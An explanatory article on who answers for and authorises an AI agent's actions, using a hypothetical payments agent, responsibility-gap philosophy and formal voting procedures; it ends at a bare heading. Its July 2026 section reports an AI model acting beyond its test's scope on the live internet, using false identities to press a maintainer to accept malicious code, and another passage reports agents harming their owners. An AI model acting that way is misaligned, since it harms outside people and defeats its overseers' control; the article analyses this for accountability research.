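# Assigning responsibility and authority before an autonomous system acts

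## What it means to assign responsibility before a system acts

Assigning responsibility before an autonomous system acts means establishing which person or organisation will answer for its actions and who gave it permission to take them. The subject draws on moral philosophy, liability law and computer security, where engineers have long decided what each user and program may do. It has become urgent because companies now let AI agents (software that uses a language model to plan a task and other programs to carry it out) send emails, change databases and spend money. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital-sector regulator, acknowledges that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale". Some of the actions no one is watching are also hard to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and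 Osindero, 2026) lists executing a trade, deleting a database and sending an external email as irreversible tasks, and argues that these need stricter safeguards than drafting an email does.

### A payments agent and the people around it

In a hypothetical firm, an AI agent pays supplier invoices. The finance manager has authorized it to pay up to $10,000 a day. A platform administrator runs the payment gateway, the software that passes payment instructions to the bank. An outside vendor supplies and updates the agent. The agent reads a $2,400 invoice that nobody at the firm has looked at, matches it to a purchase order, selects it for payment and sends the instruction.

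Autonomous execution means that a system chooses an action and carries it out without a person deciding that step. The term applies to each step separately. If a firm required a clerk to approve every invoice above $5,000, an agent handling its invoices would execute the small payments autonomously and only propose the large ones.

Trade law already has a wider definition. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries may enact. It is meant to enable automation, including AI, in international contracts (UN Information Service, 2024). The Model Law defines an automated system as a computer system that can act without "the necessary review or intervention of a natural person", whether or not the program is deterministic. A bank's standing order would seem to qualify, although a person has already fixed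 the payee, the sum and the date. The payments agent picks the payee and the sum itself, so the manager who grants the limit does not know which payments will follow.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions open to it given its tools and its permissions on them, from its autonomy, the degree to which it decides how to pursue a goal. The $10,000 limit narrows the agent's action-space but doesn't change its autonomy, since the agent still picks the invoices within the limit. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement, from highest to lowest: a person reviews and approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or observes, perhaps with an audit afterwards. The firm is at the lowest level for any payment under the limit.

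The firm is the principal, the organisation on whose behalf the agent acts. It is also the deployer, because it puts the agent to use, while the vendor built it. If an accounting bureau ran the agent for the firm, the bureau would be the deployer and the firm would still be the principal. The finance manager holds some of the firm's authority, and the administrator is in charge of a piece of infrastructure. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) describes some recent European rules as dividing responsibility for an action along the chain from provider (here, the vendor) to deployer to overseer, with each link given the share it can bear. That share depends on knowledge and control, which differ between the parties. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the company behind a model may know of a recurring weakness that its customers cannot see. Equally, only the firm knows that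 a supplier has just changed banks.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice for $6,000. Asking who is responsible can then mean several things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of responsibility, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Anything that helped to bring the loss about is causally responsible for it. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The forger and the agent both pass this test, and the manager's grant, the administrator's settings and last week's update from the vendor might too. Because the test is so easy to pass, it helps an investigator decide where to look but is a poor guide to whom to blame.

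Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. On this account, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. Porter and colleagues also say that a proper assignment should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the holder's capabilities and support, and not conflict with the holder's other duties. An assignment would fail to meet these conditions if it told a manager to "oversee the agent", which is unclear, or to inspect 300 payments before noon, which is impossible.

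Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In negligence, the most common route to liability in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm falls within the scope of the duty.

Moral responsibility has two parts, authorship and accountability. A person is an author of an outcome if they helped cause it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Others may hold that person to account, with blame or a demand for an apology, only if the person also failed to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care. Some philosophers argue that autonomous systems can create a responsibility gap, in which no one meets these conditions.

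Role-responsibility is mostly prospective, meaning that a person holds the duty before anything has happened, while liability and blame are retrospective. A breach of a prior duty usually grounds later liability, but Porter and colleagues insist that the connection is one of necessary conditions, never sufficient ones, so identifying who held the duty does not settle who is liable or to blame. Naming someone on a form before the agent runs can create a duty, but it cannot make it true that the person caused a later loss, could have prevented it or could have foreseen it. The law can go further than morality and attach liability to a position regardless of the holder's own fault, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's wrong.

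A prospective duty also has to be performed. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that overseeing a system ahead of events is itself performing a duty that comes with a role, so a scheme of oversight needs no separate theory of responsibility. This holds only if the overseer actually tracks, inspects and revises. A finance manager who sets the $10,000 limit in January and never looks at the payments again still has the duty but is not performing it.

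### Authority, permission and ability

Authority is the right to decide, which the finance manager has over the agent's spending. Permission is what a rule or an access system allows, and the agent has permission to pay up to $10,000 a day. Ability is whether someone can actually make the thing happen. In most offices the same people usually have all three, so the differences are easy to miss.

Sileno, Pascucci and Markovich, in *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question*, use a case from canon law to distinguish permission to act from the power to act. A man who leaves the priesthood keeps the sacramental powers of his ordination and loses only the permission to use them. If he uses them anyway, the act still has its effect. Sileno and colleagues observe that computer systems tend to hide this distinction, because designers usually assume that granting a permission on a system is the same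 as conferring the power to act on it. The assumption fails in digital markets, where the infrastructure enables fraudulent schemes that the rules prohibit and that are mostly discovered afterwards.

In the payments case, too, the administrator can change 10,000 to 50,000 in the gateway's settings and the bank will pay, even though the administrator has no authority over the firm's spending. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (Wang and Liu, 2026) describes a similar situation in software teams. A repository administrator may be able to merge code without any authority to accept the business or safety risk, while a compliance officer may have that authority but lack the credentials to deploy anything. Like the compliance officer, the finance manager has authority but no access to the settings, and has to reach the administrator by phone to stop the agent on a Friday evening.

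| Party | Authority over spending | Permission | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Decides the agent's limit | May set the limit under company policy; has no gateway login | Can change or stop payments only through the administrator |
| Platform administrator | None | May maintain the gateway and its settings | Can raise the limit, lower it or shut the agent out |
| Agent | None of its own | May pay up to $10,000 a day | Can pay whatever the gateway lets through |
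| Vendor | None | May update the agent under its contract | Can change how the agent selects invoices |

The agent's row shows the same permission whether the limit is only written in the agent's instructions or is enforced by the gateway, but what the agent is able to do differs. With instructions alone, the agent can exceed the limit if the model doesn't follow them, whereas the gateway keeps the total within the limit whatever the model does.

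Effective control is the ability to cause, prevent or change an action, whatever one's title. On the night of a bad payment, the administrator has more of it than the manager, and the vendor may have had more than either when it shipped the last update. Holding people accountable for more than they have the authority and ability to affect is unfair and does little to prevent the next loss.

### Naming who answers, and tying permission to its source

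Assigning responsibility before an autonomous system acts means naming an accountable party, who must explain an action, put it right or bear the sanction for it. Assigning authority means tying the agent's permission to someone entitled to give it, usually through a grant, which is a recorded permission that specifies who gives it, to which agent, for what actions, up to what limit and until when.

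A firm might name a responsible person without giving that person control over the agent's permissions. Its register of AI systems lists the finance manager as the agent's owner, but the agent logs in to the gateway through a shared account that the administrator set up during testing. When the forged invoice goes through, the gateway's log records the shared account but not who allowed the agent to pay. The manager has to answer for a permission they may never have given and cannot withdraw. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), on agents in small and medium-sized companies, proposes much the same division of work, in which the agent prepares the validation of an invoice and finance owns booking and payment. It also warns against turning employees into "liability buffers" who are "formally responsible but practically powerless".

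The named owner also cannot count on the agent to act in their interest. In the case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents could be led to harm their own nominal owners, for example by making destructive changes to files or running infinite loops that used up resources. The people and agents involved often treated the owner as the responsible party, but the agents did not reliably behave as though they were accountable to that owner.

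Assigning authority without responsibility causes a different failure. Suppose every payment carries a reference to a valid grant from the finance manager, and the $6,000 is well within its limit. Everyone can see who permitted the payment, but nobody was assigned to check the supplier's new bank details, and nobody has undertaken to recover the money. The manager can say, with some justification, that the grant was about amounts. AEGIS's *Article II — Authority Binding*, part of the published rules of an architecture for governing automated actions, correctly holds that without a link to an authorised actor, an organisation cannot say who authorised an action. But the link shows only who gave permission, and the person who validly authorised a class of payments may be the wrong person to answer for one bad payment within it.

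"Responsibility anchor" and "authority binding" are recent terms, and writers use them to mean several things. In *The Responsibility Anchor* (He, 2026), an anchor is a position whose occupant can suffer a real loss from a sanction. Wang and Liu mean a person or organisational role with formal authority to accept or reject the risk that remains in a piece of software. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) uses "accountability anchoring" for a property of certain tasks that require a specific human to bear legal, professional or fiduciary responsibility for the outcome, even though the tasks may be trivial to compute. In *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the anchor is the point in a task where human judgment enters, such as the final sign-off on a judicial decision.

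Sources also define "binding" differently. AEGIS includes the actor's identity, level of authority and scope, along with a record of each, and requires any delegation to be explicit and limited in time. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) separates identity binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, from delegation, which limits the authority that passes to each agent. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) uses a much narrower form of authority that covers only one fully specified action, so a general right to pay invoices would not be enough to release a particular payment.

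Here, responsibility anchoring means settling, before a system acts, which person or organisation will answer for what it does. Authority binding means tying the system's permission to act to an identified person or body entitled to give that permission. A record that traces a limit on the system to the administrator who typed it in is therefore not authority binding, because the administrator had no right to decide the limit.

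### What the firm must settle before the first payment

Research on assistants that act for one user but affect others has arrived at a short set of questions about permission. According to *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of that work, they are which principal the assistant represents, whether an approval is valid for that principal, and whether the action stays within the authorised scope. On the side of answerability, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes that responsibility should follow control over the action, knowledge or foreseeability of the risk, capacity to prevent the harm, and formal duties, and that every autonomous scientific system should have a "responsibility map". A firm with a payments agent needs one as well. Each entry on it should give the named party some power over the payment, since otherwise it is only a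 name on a record. The firm has to be able to answer the following:

1. On whose behalf does the agent pay? If the firm has two subsidiaries, a manager's approval in one may count for nothing in the other.
2. Did the finance manager have the authority to grant $10,000 a day, and does company policy let a manager grant it to software?
3. What does the grant cover? New suppliers, refunds and foreign currencies all need an answer, and the grant needs an expiry date.
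4. May the agent pass work to a sub-agent, meaning an agent that receives its task and authority from another agent? If so, do the two share one limit or have $10,000 each?
5. Who can stop the agent, and how fast? If only the administrator can, an administrator has to be on call whenever the agent is paying.
6. Which payments wait for a person's approval, and what information will that person have?
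7. What does the gateway check in the moment before the money leaves, and whose record of the limit does it use?
8. Who at the firm hears about it when the vendor changes the agent? The manager chose $10,000 with the old version in mind.
9. Who explains a bad payment, who tries to recover the money, and who bears the loss if the attempt fails? The answer may be a different party each time.

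## How responsibility is lost between a system and its operators

In a responsibility gap, nobody could have controlled or foreseen the harm that a machine caused, so nobody deserves the blame. In other cases, several people had some control and some knowledge, and each can blame another. Naming a responsible party in advance helps in these cases because it establishes who had which duty. In a responsibility gap, it would only assign blame to someone who could not have prevented the harm.

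### The argument for a gap

People normally hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does, which is fair as long as one of them decides how it behaves. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines undermine two of the usual conditions for moral responsibility: that the person could have chosen otherwise (the control condition) and that they knew what the choice was likely to cause (the knowledge condition).

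According to Matthias, the programmer's control weakens in stages. Someone who writes explicit rules can reread them and find the faulty one. A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, which nobody can read as rules. A system that learns by trial and reward may go on learning after it is sold, and its mistakes are part of how it learns. The programmer has even less control over programs that evolve their own code. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility will not cover everything they do. Most of today's AI agents run on fixed weights, so his worry about learning after sale applies less to them, but nobody can predict which invoice an agent will pay by looking at those weights.

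In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use weapons controlled by advanced AI, because a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths in it and nobody can fairly answer for the deaths these weapons cause. In his example, an AI-controlled aircraft deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. The programmers may have warned the military that the system could attack the wrong targets, and the system may do things they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander knew the weapon was risky, and armies do hold officers responsible for shells that go astray. But a shell does not choose its target, and Sparrow thought that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the officer for the choice. He also thought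 that nobody could punish the machine, because it cannot suffer.

Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what produced it and could reasonably have foreseen it.
2. The makers and operators of a learning system can neither control nor foresee what it does in a particular case.
3. The system itself cannot be to blame.
4. Nobody else is better placed than the makers and operators.
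5. Someone ought to be to blame for the harm all the same.

Premises 1 to 4 show only that nobody is to blame, which is also true of a lightning strike. Premise 5 is needed to turn that absence of blame into a gap. Sparrow derives it from the ethics of war. In an office, it comes from comparing the agent with a person. If a clerk paid a forged invoice without looking at the bank details, the firm would blame the clerk. When an agent does the same thing, the fault looks familiar, but there is no clerk to blame.

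### What can go missing besides blame

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that this debate has focused too much on blame. Matthias and Sparrow describe a culpability gap, where nobody can fairly be blamed or punished. A moral accountability gap opens when people can no longer understand and explain their own part in what happened. In the payments example, the finance manager may be willing to explain a payment to an angry supplier but able to say only that "the agent matched it". A public accountability gap is the same failure in an institution that owes citizens an explanation, such as a benefits office that can't say why its software stopped someone's payments.

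Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's active responsibility gap concerns duties held before anything goes wrong. It exists when the people who design, run or use a system are unaware of their duties towards others, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. A manager who is registered as an agent's owner but has never been told what an owner does is in this gap, even if the software is simple and predictable. They therefore trace the four responsibility gaps they identify to organisations and law as well as technology, and doubt that a single technical or legal fix would close them all. The active gap matters most when assigning responsibility in advance, because it is the one gap that an assignment can close directly.

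### Many hands and accountability sinks

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related problem in government, which he called the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. In his view, each official is responsible for their own contribution, unless they acted in excusable ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected putting all the blame on whoever is at the top or on the organisation as a whole.

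Helen Nissenbaum brought the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. The software had errors, the design relied on it where earlier models had hardware safety locks, and the manufacturer was slow to act on reports from hospitals. Nissenbaum identified three more barriers to accountability. People treat bugs as inevitable and therefore nobody's fault, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. The excuse about bugs is even easier to make for AI models, since people expect them to go wrong occasionally.

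Dan Davies describes a different mechanism, the accountability sink, in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). A sink breaks the link between the people who make a decision and the people it affects, typically by handing the decision to a policy or a system. An airline passenger who loses a seat can complain only to gate staff, who did not write the policy and cannot change it, and the people who wrote it never hear the complaint. Many hands can arise by accident as an organisation grows, whereas a sink is often useful to managers because it spares them the consequences of unpopular decisions. A payments agent could easily become a sink. Suppose it keeps rejecting a genuine supplier's invoices, and the help desk can see the rejections but cannot override them. The supplier goes unpaid, and nobody who could pay the bill knows there is a problem.

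Responsibility is diffused when the control and knowledge it requires are spread over several parties, and there is a true gap when the parties lack them even in combination. Researchers have formal definitions of both, so a designer can look for them in advance. A rough test is to ask whether pooling what everyone knew and could do would have prevented the harm. Suppose a firm's agent pays a forged invoice. The vendor knew that the agent ignores changes of bank details, the administrator had noticed that the supplier's details had changed, and the manager could have had the payment held. Together they could have stopped it. Somebody should have brought those facts together, and the firm can give a named person that job. If the forgery would have deceived all of them even after they shared what they knew, reassigning duties would not have helped.

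### The case against gaps

The sceptics' most direct objection is to premise 2. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich reconstructs the argument for a gap and rejects its assumption that the commander has no control over whether the weapon does harm. A commander who can deploy the weapon or hold it back controls whether the harm occurs, even though the weapon determines the details. On this view, superiors can be responsible because they are in command. People already think about officers and soldiers this way, even though soldiers are far less predictable than most machines.

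Other sceptics accept that there may be no one to blame for a harm but deny that this is unusual. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023) that some of the harms are blameless, and that any blame for the others falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators. They think people should worry instead about machines whose risks are higher than is morally acceptable, a problem they call a control gap. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had argued similarly about weapons in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), where the crucial question is whether a technology distributes risk fairly. Engineers already treat bridges in the same way. They design to a tolerable rate of failure, and if a properly built bridge falls in an extraordinary storm, there may be no one to blame.

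In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard disputes the narrow idea of responsibility in premise 1. People hold one another responsible by judging character, asking for reasons and imposing sanctions, and he argues that these practices are flexible enough to take in new technology. Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges those who believe in such gaps to explain exactly when they occur and why they matter. He is not convinced by the worries that gaps have bad consequences or violate the rules of war. In *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance* (2025), Maximilian Kiener argues that many people are responsible when an AI system does harm, and that the hard part is dealing with so many of them in practice.

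Those who argue that responsibility gaps exist can fairly answer some of this by distinguishing blame for taking a risk from blame for the result. A commander who sends out a weapon with a one in 10,000 chance of attacking prisoners may have done something slightly wrong, or nothing wrong. If it then kills 40 of them, a reprimand for poor risk assessment seems far too little. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), John Danaher calls part of this problem the retribution gap: people want to punish someone for such a harm but find no suitable target. He warns that they may then punish an unsuitable one. Even if the wish to punish is a mistake, organisations have to deal with it, and it is one reason the nearest employee so often gets the blame.

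### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a hacking exercise in which AI agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 such actions AISI counted, Anthropic's Claude model Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

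Anthropic has given its side twice. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) appeared in August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, on the same day as a further report from AISI. Between them the two organisations held every function that bears on responsibility for the agent:

| Function | Who held it | What that party has said of its own part |
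|---|---|---|
| Configuring the test | AISI | Its design choices enabled the behaviour "to some degree", and it misconfigured the task prompt in a number of runs |
| Permitting internet access | AISI | It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough |
| Running the model without cyber safeguards | AISI, as a trusted testing partner of the developers | It did this to measure the models' full capability, as was common practice |
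| Supplying the model | Anthropic | The model showed two failures of alignment, and flaws in training may have contributed |
| Watching the agents | AISI directly; Anthropic through its wider monitoring | AISI had no monitoring built for this evaluation; Anthropic's monitoring work had missed third-party evaluations "above all" |

The table simplifies the question of permission. AISI opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools. It did not intend them to approach strangers, but it also did not tell them to stay off the internet or to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 followed the rules it was given until its first attempts failed. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake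 Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news summary of Anthropic's October findings, adds that the instructions in that run mistakenly prohibited the intended solution. Anthropic judged the model's overreach somewhat less severe for that reason, but called its conduct towards the maintainers "a severe form of dishonesty". The faulty instructions can't fully explain the behaviour, since AISI found that agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

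Anthropic, the supplier, described the two failures as motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. It suspects that part of the cause is training on tasks that a model can complete only, or most easily, by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which no tester could have known. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), who carried out AISI's October investigation, favour a similar explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* but say they lack the information about training that would confirm it.

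The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and shut down all the runs within an hour. According to Anthropic's report, as quoted by Deutscher, the run aimed at the software project ended because the model ran out of its token budget, the amount of text it may process, and not because of the shutdown. It was still pressing the maintainers at the time. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to Bot Mutiny, but those safeguards were switched off for the test. The people with the most effective control over the outcome were therefore the maintainer who said no and a member of the public who opened the suspicious code in a secure environment and warned others. Neither had any part in the test or had agreed to answer for it.

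Outside observers have tended to blame the configuration. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, attributes the recent testing failures at frontier developers to faulty environments that years-old security standards would have prevented. AISI (2026) agrees on the practical point, writing in October that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. But a secure environment would have hidden the model's tendencies without removing them, and Anthropic would still have been responsible for them.

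### Which premises survive

The incident is much better described as a problem of many hands than as a responsibility gap. Nobody at AISI or Anthropic could have predicted that the model would choose this project and this maintainer, so premise 2 is true of the particular act but not of the kind of act. Anthropic had described both failures in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's behaviour, and AISI had considered the risk of open internet access and accepted it. That is normally enough foresight for blame. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame even without knowing which child would step into the road. Both organisations also had control. AISI could have closed the connection, and Anthropic could have set conditions before anyone ran its model without safeguards. Anthropic has since asked outside testers of its unreleased models to keep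 the internet off by default, confirm that each task is solvable, state what is out of bounds and monitor every run live.

Some of the evidence does favour Matthias. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in simulation and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When they asked Mythos 5 directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm someone real and was out of scope. But when they let it continue the task with all 16 in place, it attacked every time. An operator who had tried to meet the knowledge condition by questioning the model would therefore have wrongly predicted that it would not attack. When the researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 attempts, so an instruction would probably have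 helped in July. However, the researchers note that operators usually put such limits in the prompt, where a model may treat them differently.

Tests of newer models may not restore the missing knowledge. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1% or fewer. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models were better behaved or only better at recognising when their behaviour was being tested. If developers can't tell either, a deployer who relies on such results has a better excuse than AISI had in July.

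Control also depends on when someone tries to use it. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs started from early points, but in only 13% after researchers edited its earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited record made clear that the targets were real developers. These replays simulate one incident, with other models standing in for the outside world. They still suggest that someone who can only correct an agent midway may have much less control than someone who sets its limits beforehand, unless the person correcting it can also cut it off.

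Premise 1 is sound for blame but not for liability or the duty to explain and repair, which can fall on a party that is not at fault. Premise 3 holds for present systems. Anthropic used the moral language of dishonesty to describe its model, but the two organisations had to halt tests, notify the people affected and change their procedures. Retraining a model may correct it but does not compensate anyone. Premise 4 is weaker than it looks because the makers and operators in Matthias's argument are whole organisations, which include particular people who accepted a risk, dismissed a warning or wrote a faulty prompt.

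That leaves a smaller class of harms, in which everyone took proper care and the system did something of a kind nobody had reason to expect. Whether to call these gaps or accidents depends on premise 5. The sceptics have the stronger argument about blame, because if the precautions were adequate, it is hard to say what anyone should be blamed for. This class will shrink as incidents become public. After August 2026, an organisation that gives a capable agent a difficult hacking task, an open connection and no live monitoring can hardly say that it had no reason to expect harm.

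The clearest gap in the July case is in active responsibility. Agents acted on the live internet for three days, and nobody seems to have had the job of watching them as they worked. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action as it happens. Somebody will have to decide what counts as out of scope, respond to alarms and have the authority to end the run.

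## Working out in advance who has power over an outcome

A firm can find out before any loss whether the people it names can affect what a system does, because the design already shows who acts, in what order and with what options. Suppose the firm with the payments agent wants three reviewers, Ruth, Sam and Tess, to look at every invoice above $5,000 before the agent pays it. The firm must also decide how to combine their opinions, and that choice determines whether any one of them could stop a forgery alone.

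### Who could have prevented the payment

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt formulated, and argued against, the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Naumov and Tao (2025) use this principle to test procedures in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, that person had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. A procedure has a gap if it can end in an outcome for which no individual is responsible, and it allows diffusion if two or more people can be responsible for the same outcome. These definitions are much narrower than the ones philosophers argue about, because they depend only on what each person could have done.

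To apply the test, a designer draws the procedure as a tree, with a branch for each choice and an outcome at the end of each path. The designer then works back from the ends, marking every point from which a given person can force the payment to be released and every point from which they can force it to be blocked. A person can force an outcome if they have a move after which they can still force it at the next point, whatever the others do. They are responsible for an outcome if the path to it passes through a point where they could have forced the opposite.

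Suppose all three reviewers must approve a payment, and they answer at the same time. If the payment goes out, all three are responsible because each could have stopped it by refusing, so there is diffusion. If someone refuses, the payment is blocked and there is a gap, because no single reviewer could have forced its release. American Minuteman II missiles have a similar launch procedure. Once the President gives the order, two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. The President and both officers are responsible for a launch, but if an officer doesn't turn the key, no individual is responsible for the failure to launch.

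Under a secret ballot in which two approvals out of three are enough, Ruth can't stop a payment by refusing, because Sam and Tess may both approve it. Nor can she secure one by approving it, because they may both refuse. The same is true of Sam and Tess, so there is a gap in all eight combinations of votes. The test counts only strategies that work however the others vote. There is therefore a gap even in a 2–1 result, where either member of the majority would have changed the outcome by switching, because they would have had to know how the others were voting.

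If the reviewers vote aloud in turn, with Ruth first, Sam second and Tess last, the later voters gain some power. Ruth can't force either result. If she approves, Sam can force a release by approving too, but he can't force a block, because Tess may side with Ruth. If Ruth refuses, Sam can force a block but not a release. Tess can force either result when Ruth and Sam disagree, but neither when they agree. The firm could instead have Ruth and Sam give advice and let Tess decide.

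| Procedure | Responsible if the payment goes out | Responsible if it is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three must approve, answering together | All three (diffusion) | Nobody (gap) |
| Two of three, secret ballot | Nobody (gap) | Nobody (gap) |
| Two of three, voting in turn | Nobody if Ruth and Sam both approve; Tess if only Ruth does; Sam and Tess if Ruth refuses | Nobody if Ruth and Sam both refuse; Tess if only Ruth does; Sam and Tess if Ruth approves |
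| Two advisers, then Tess decides | Tess | Tess |

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, mention a majority vote by paper ballot as a way to avoid diffusion without putting anyone in sole charge. The vote avoids diffusion only because it leaves nobody responsible, so a firm that checked only for diffusion would find no problem with a secret ballot.

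A refusal can also leave a gap in responsibility, even though somebody plainly refused. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, addresses this with a second kind of responsibility, for "seeing to" an outcome. A person sees to an outcome if they could guarantee it from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the choice that removed the last chance of any other outcome. Shi's example is Montana's procedure for executive clemency as it stood in 2014, where a board had to recommend clemency before the governor could grant it. A board that says no is not responsible under the first definition, because it could not have made the governor free the prisoner, but it has seen to it that the prisoner stays in prison. Likewise, if all three reviewers must approve and they answer in turn, the first to refuse has seen to it that the supplier is not paid.

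The second definition doesn't close every gap. When Ruth and Sam both approve a forged invoice in the open vote, Sam's vote decides the matter, but he could not have guaranteed the payment from the start. He has not seen to it, and he had no certain way to prevent it.

### Why avoiding gaps requires a sole decider

Only the last procedure in the table has neither gaps nor diffusion, and it gives one person control. Naumov and Tao proved that a procedure with a yes-or-no result, in which everyone knows what has happened so far, has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. In an elected dictatorship, every possible path through the process reaches a point where some person, called a dictator, can force either result. The dictator may differ from path to path, so the earlier steps can be a way of choosing who decides.

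If somebody on every path could have forced either result, that person could have prevented whatever result followed, so the procedure has no gaps. Conversely, suppose a procedure has no gaps, but the first person on a path who can force anything can force only a release. The process can then continue to a release without this person ever gaining the power to block it. Because there are no gaps, somebody must have been able to force a block. Nobody had that power earlier, and nobody else could have had it later, because two people can't have the power to force opposite results at the same time. The first person with any power must therefore have been able to force either result.

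A procedure can be an elected dictatorship without looking like one. For example, Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can either decide a question personally or hand it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. The dean, not the committee's members, is responsible for whatever the committee decides. By the same reasoning, a manager who could approve or refuse each invoice but leaves the choice to an agent is responsible for every payment the agent makes. This agrees with Himmelreich's view of commanders.

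Naumov and Tao proved a similar result about diffusion, where more than one person is responsible for an outcome. When people act in turn and know all the earlier moves, any procedure without diffusion must be an elected dictatorship, and with only two people it must have a single dictator from the start. But a procedure with a dictator can still have diffusion. In their simplified model of American lawmaking, which treats Congress as one party, Congress is a dictator because it can reject a bill outright or pass it over a veto. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure because either could have made it law.

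The theorem about gaps does not extend to procedures with a third possible result, such as "maybe". These can be free of gaps without having a dictator anywhere. It is enough that one person can prevent any particular result, even if they can't choose among the others. The theorem may therefore not apply to an approval screen with a "refer to head office" button.

Naumov and Tao's other condition, which matters more to a firm, is that people must know their strategy as well as have one. If one person holds a long and a short straw and another picks, the second has a winning move but doesn't know which it is, so it would be absurd to hold them responsible for losing. A reviewer always knows how to stop a payment. But if the outcome that matters is a correct decision, where genuine invoices are paid and forged ones are not, a reviewer who can't tell them apart is in the same position as the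 person picking a straw. When knowledge is incomplete, the theorem no longer holds in its simple form. In a procedure without gaps, each path still has a person who can force either result, but that person may know how to force only one.

The test doesn't take intention into account, so Tess is equally responsible for a forged payment whether she was deceived or took a bribe. It also captures little about duty. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) represent what people ought to do with a formula that marks which combinations of actions are unacceptable. In one of their examples, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. The formula rules out both factories polluting but doesn't specify which must hold back. A company rule that "someone" must telephone a new supplier has the same defect.

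### How hard gaps are to find

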